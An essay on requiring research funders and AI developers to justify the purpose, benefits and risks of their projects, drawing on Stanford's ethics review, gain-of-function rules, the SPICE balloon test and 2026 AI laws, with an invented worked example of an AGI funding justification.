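3. At least two panel members read each proposal, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond, several times if necessary.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute decides.

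In early versions, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore started asking what applicants would do about the risk, a question that is harder to answer with reassurance.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Some of the resulting changes affected the research. A team building AI tutors had to explain how it would avoid putting teachers out of work, and it committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Other changes were milder, such as a commitment from a team working on sensors that detect stress, which an oppressive employer could misuse. The team promised to explain the importance of the sensors' privacy features in every paper.

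The researchers surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. All 23 were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67% said so. Michael Bernstein, one of the founders, says in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

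These are opinions from people who had recently received a grant. Nobody measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied because of the review, so they were probably keener on it than most. Stanford's 58% can't be compared directly with ICLR's 17%, because the first is based on what researchers said about their plans and the second on what they did to their papers. Stanford's case for reviewing early is still good, since a plan is much easier to change than a finished experiment.

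By November 2024, as Stanford HAI reported, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. In one, researchers wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. They realised that others could use it to design poisons, so they consulted policymakers, companies and scientists. They decided the existing guidance was inadequate and came back to the panel, which began developing its own.

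The panel mostly helps researchers do their projects more safely. If no reasonable precaution is enough, it explains to the team why it thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and tells the funder. For AGI that last step would matter most, because many of the feared harms come from achieving the goal rather than from pursuing it carelessly.

### Dangerous pathogens and a balloon

Biologists seeking US government money for some of the riskiest experiments have had to show that the work was worth the danger. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure for proposed experiments likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more infectious or more deadly. A panel assessed each proposal against eight criteria, two of which would suit AGI research well. The potential benefits to society had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way to answer the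 same question equally well. For example, someone studying how a flu virus adapts to mammals would have had to explain why a weakened strain wouldn't work.

The procedure achieved less than its criteria called for. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, because it saw only those a funding agency chose to refer. It also met in private, so outsiders couldn't judge the reasons that had persuaded it. The first problem would recur if an AGI laboratory decided for itself whether its next system was dangerous enough to need review.

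The government published a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and to pause funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it* reports that NSF's 2026 draft rules would bar funding for research that would lead to a dangerous gain of function in an infectious agent or toxin, but would not cover work done only on computers. Under a rule like this, reviewers decide whether a project fits a definition instead of weighing benefits against risks or looking for a safer method. That is quicker and leaves less room for special pleading, but it would work badly for AGI, which has no agreed definition.

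British funders tried a different approach with SPICE, a project that studied whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the Earth. The team planned a nearly harmless test, sending a balloon up about a kilometre and pumping water through a hose. But one of the research councils funding the project required the team to pass a review, called a "stage gate", before going further. The same council had earlier run a pilot that asked applicants about risks and ethical concerns. In 2011 an independent panel considered whether the test was safe and legal, and whether the team had clearly explained its purpose, described the possible future uses and their effects, and identified a way to find out what the public thought of them.

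The panel wanted more work on the questions about future uses and public views, and the council postponed the test. In 2012 the team cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application. The laboratory and computer research continued. The panel was not solely responsible for the cancellation, but it had made the researchers account for where their work was heading as well as for the water the test would release. A funder could require a similar review before each larger training run of an AGI programme, and keep funding theoretical work while a run awaits approval.

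### What AI developers must justify in late 2026

AI companies must now explain much more than they did in 2020, but almost all of it concerns danger. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose models must document the tasks they intend a model to perform and the reasons for their main design choices. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society and report serious incidents. But the Act doesn't require companies to show that people need a model or that a narrower system wouldn't be enough. It exempts models that developers build and use only for scientific research. It also bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, so European lawmakers are willing to judge a purpose when they think it is bad enough.

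California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is similar. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. They must also list a new model's intended uses when they release it, though a phrase like "general assistance with writing, research and code" would probably be enough. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harm.

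The companies' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, apply once a company has decided to build. They set out which dangerous capabilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and which safeguards to apply. A company could follow its framework fully without explaining why it wanted the model. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These measures, too, are ways to supervise a project that is already going ahead.

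A safety case comes closest to the kind of argument that critics of AGI want. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to AI training. The threshold rule implies that how safe a system must be depends on what people would lose if it were never built, so a developer who leaves the benefit out of a safety case has left out part of the argument.

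### Public funders that ask what a project is for

Some public funders make applicants explain the point of their work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses a set of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran it in the 1970s. Applicants have to explain without jargon what they are trying to do, then say how people do it today, what is new about their approach, who cares, what difference success would make, what it will cost, and what "exams" along the way would show whether it is working. Applicants proposing to build AGI would have to compare it with current practice, including narrow systems and human experts. Heilmeier's list also has a question about risks, but applicants can answer it by discussing only the risk that the project will fail, and no question covers who would suffer if it succeeded.

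*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union reviewed proposals under its 2014–2020 research programme. Reviewers scored proposals for mobility and training grants on excellence, impact and implementation, but scored European Research Council proposals on excellence alone. All applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and staff or outside experts checked every proposal in line for funding. European Research Council applicants therefore had to think about ethics, but didn't have to promise any benefit to society.

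None of these funders' questions would make an applicant explain why a system has to be general.

### A justification for an imaginary programme

Here is an example of a one-page justification a funder could require. A health ministry wants to spend $600 million over six years on a general AI system for antibiotic research. The ministry, the programme and all the figures are invented.

| Question | The ministry's answer |
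|---|---|
| What is the benefit? | A 25% chance of getting 40 new antibiotics into clinical trials, or ten on average. Each should save about 10,000 lives, after allowing for drugs that fail. |
| Why does this need generality? | Bacteria develop resistance in ways nobody foresees. The system must apply what it learns to new mechanisms and move between chemistry, genetics and trial design. It doesn't need to trade shares or win arguments, so we will not train it to. |
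| What else could the money do? | On average it would bring four new antibiotics to trial through narrow drug-design systems, three through guaranteed payments to drug companies, or six through existing general models and more laboratories. |
| What risk do we accept? | At most a 1 in 2 million chance that the system kills everyone. Outside evaluators must support this figure before each larger training run. |
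| Who bears the risk? | Everybody, including people abroad who can't vote here and may never get the drugs. Taxpayers lose the money if it fails. |
| What would end the programme? | After two years, outside scientists will test the system on 50 unpublished problems. If it does no better than existing models in the same laboratories, or if evaluators can't support the risk figure, we will spend the rest of the money on the best alternative. |

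A reviewer can dispute nearly every line of this, which is its main advantage over a mission statement. One might point out that several companies have gone bankrupt after developing new antibiotics, because doctors keep new ones in reserve, so hospitals buy few of them. Perhaps the payments to drug companies would do far more than the ministry thinks.

The case also depends heavily on the 25% estimate. The best alternative would produce six antibiotics, so the programme is the better choice only if its chance of producing 40 is above 6/40, or 15%. By the two-year review, the programme will have spent $200 million, and the remaining $400 million would buy about four antibiotics through the alternative, so the programme should continue only if its chance of success is above 4/40, or 10%. If the ministry writes this threshold down in advance, it will find it harder to carry on just because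 it has already spent so much. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat a complaint that AI researchers often present results as achievements without specifying what would have counted as finding no effect. The 50-problem test is meant to prevent that.

The comparison with alternatives also changes how much risk makes sense. The programme would save 100,000 lives on average and the best alternative 60,000, so choosing AGI would save 40,000 more. A disaster that killed all eight billion people would cancel that gain if its chance were 1 in 200,000 (40,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000). If the ministry ignored the alternative, it would get a limit of 1 in 80,000 and accept two and a half times as much risk. Both limits are based only on people alive now and assume that the alternatives are safe. The ministry has set its own limit ten times lower, to leave a margin for error.

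Nobody today could produce evidence that a powerful general system has less than a 1 in 2 million chance of causing extinction, so the ministry couldn't start a training run that carried any serious possibility of extinction under its own rules. In the meantime, it could pay for the laboratories, the narrow systems and safety research. A ministry that had written only about "transformative benefits for patients" might not have noticed the problem.

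Larger promised benefits could justify more risk. If a programme were expected to save 40 million extra lives, the break-even chance would be 1 in 200. This would tempt applicants to exaggerate, so reviewers should check the largest promised benefits most carefully.

### Whether the answers would become boilerplate

Researchers are good at writing what funders want to read. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics review has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, who treat approval as a hurdle to get over. The two-word NeurIPS statements support this claim. An applicant can also now get a page on benefits to society from a language model in seconds.

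Better questions help, as Stanford found when it began asking for design decisions. A reviewer can also put another project's name at the top of the page. If the text still makes sense, as "advancing knowledge for the benefit of humanity" would, the applicant hasn't given a reason for this project. The ministry's 50 unpublished problems are specific enough to pass this test.

Dawson and colleagues would add a review after the research as well as before it. Researchers who know that somebody will compare their promises with their results have a reason to promise only what they expect to deliver. Bernstein and colleagues planned to have researchers revisit their statements in their annual reports to the institute. An AGI funder could publish both the original page and the later assessment, which would make it harder for a programme that missed its targets to reuse the same claims with another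 funder. A determined applicant could still bluff, but false claims are much easier to catch when they are specific.

Ethics review also adds work. According to R&D World, NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year, makes about 8,300 awards and estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours of work. Assigning two ethics reviewers to every proposal would mean 86,000 readings a year. Reviewing only likely winners, as Stanford does, would cut that to about 17,000. David Magnus, another founder of the Stanford review, calls scale its biggest challenge. Scale is a much smaller problem for AGI, because very few programmes could plausibly build it and each is expensive enough to justify a few weeks of somebody's time.

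### Whether private money escapes

The companies most likely to build AGI don't need a grant, so neither NSF nor Stanford's institute can withhold money from them. Conferences have a little more influence. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2020 had at least one author from industry. But a company that disliked the questions could stop publishing and lose very little.

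Governments can demand reasons from private companies. Under European law, a new kind of activity that exposes people to radiation must be justified before anyone may start it, meaning that its economic, social or other benefits must outweigh the harm it may do to health. In 2010 British ministers made this decision about two designs of nuclear reactor that energy companies wanted to build. They judged each design once, rather than for every power station, and safety licensing was a separate step.

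A law on AGI could work the same way, with one public decision about whether to allow systems above some level of generality and power, followed by safety checks on each system. The nuclear example also shows how such a decision can become a formality. British ministers had already said they wanted new nuclear power stations, so they unsurprisingly found them justified. A government that had declared it intended to win an AI race would be just as likely to approve AGI, so an independent body or the legislature would be a better judge.

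Without a new law, governments could still make the one-page justification a condition of public contracts, or of public land and electricity for data centres. This would reach only companies that want something from the state, though most of the largest ones do.

### Research with no foreseeable use

A mathematician studying why neural networks learn may not know how anyone will use the answer. Forcing her to invent a use would waste her time and teach her to exaggerate, which is a good reason to excuse her from most of the form. Stone's wish to free some scientists from practical objectives is sensible for work like hers. Wanting to understand something is enough justification for a small grant for harmless work.

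A programme that intends to build AGI can't excuse itself from giving reasons by saying that nobody can foresee the uses, because its leaders raise money by saying what the system would be good for. If they said the uses were unforeseeable, they would lose their main argument for the expense. Funders and reviewers should ask for more justification as the cost and danger of the work increase, so they might ask for one sentence on theoretical work and a full page on each large training run.

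Public funding has usually been more practical in its aims than scientists like to remember. Issues in Science and Technology's *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* notes that for most of its history NSF has also supported research aimed at particular uses, although Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report led to NSF, praised "the free play of free intellects". In his September letter, Stone distinguishes calls that let scientists follow their curiosity from those in which NSF names the objective and lets them choose the method. If a public funder named AGI as the objective, the funder itself would have to give the reasons for pursuing it, since the applicants would only be answering its call.
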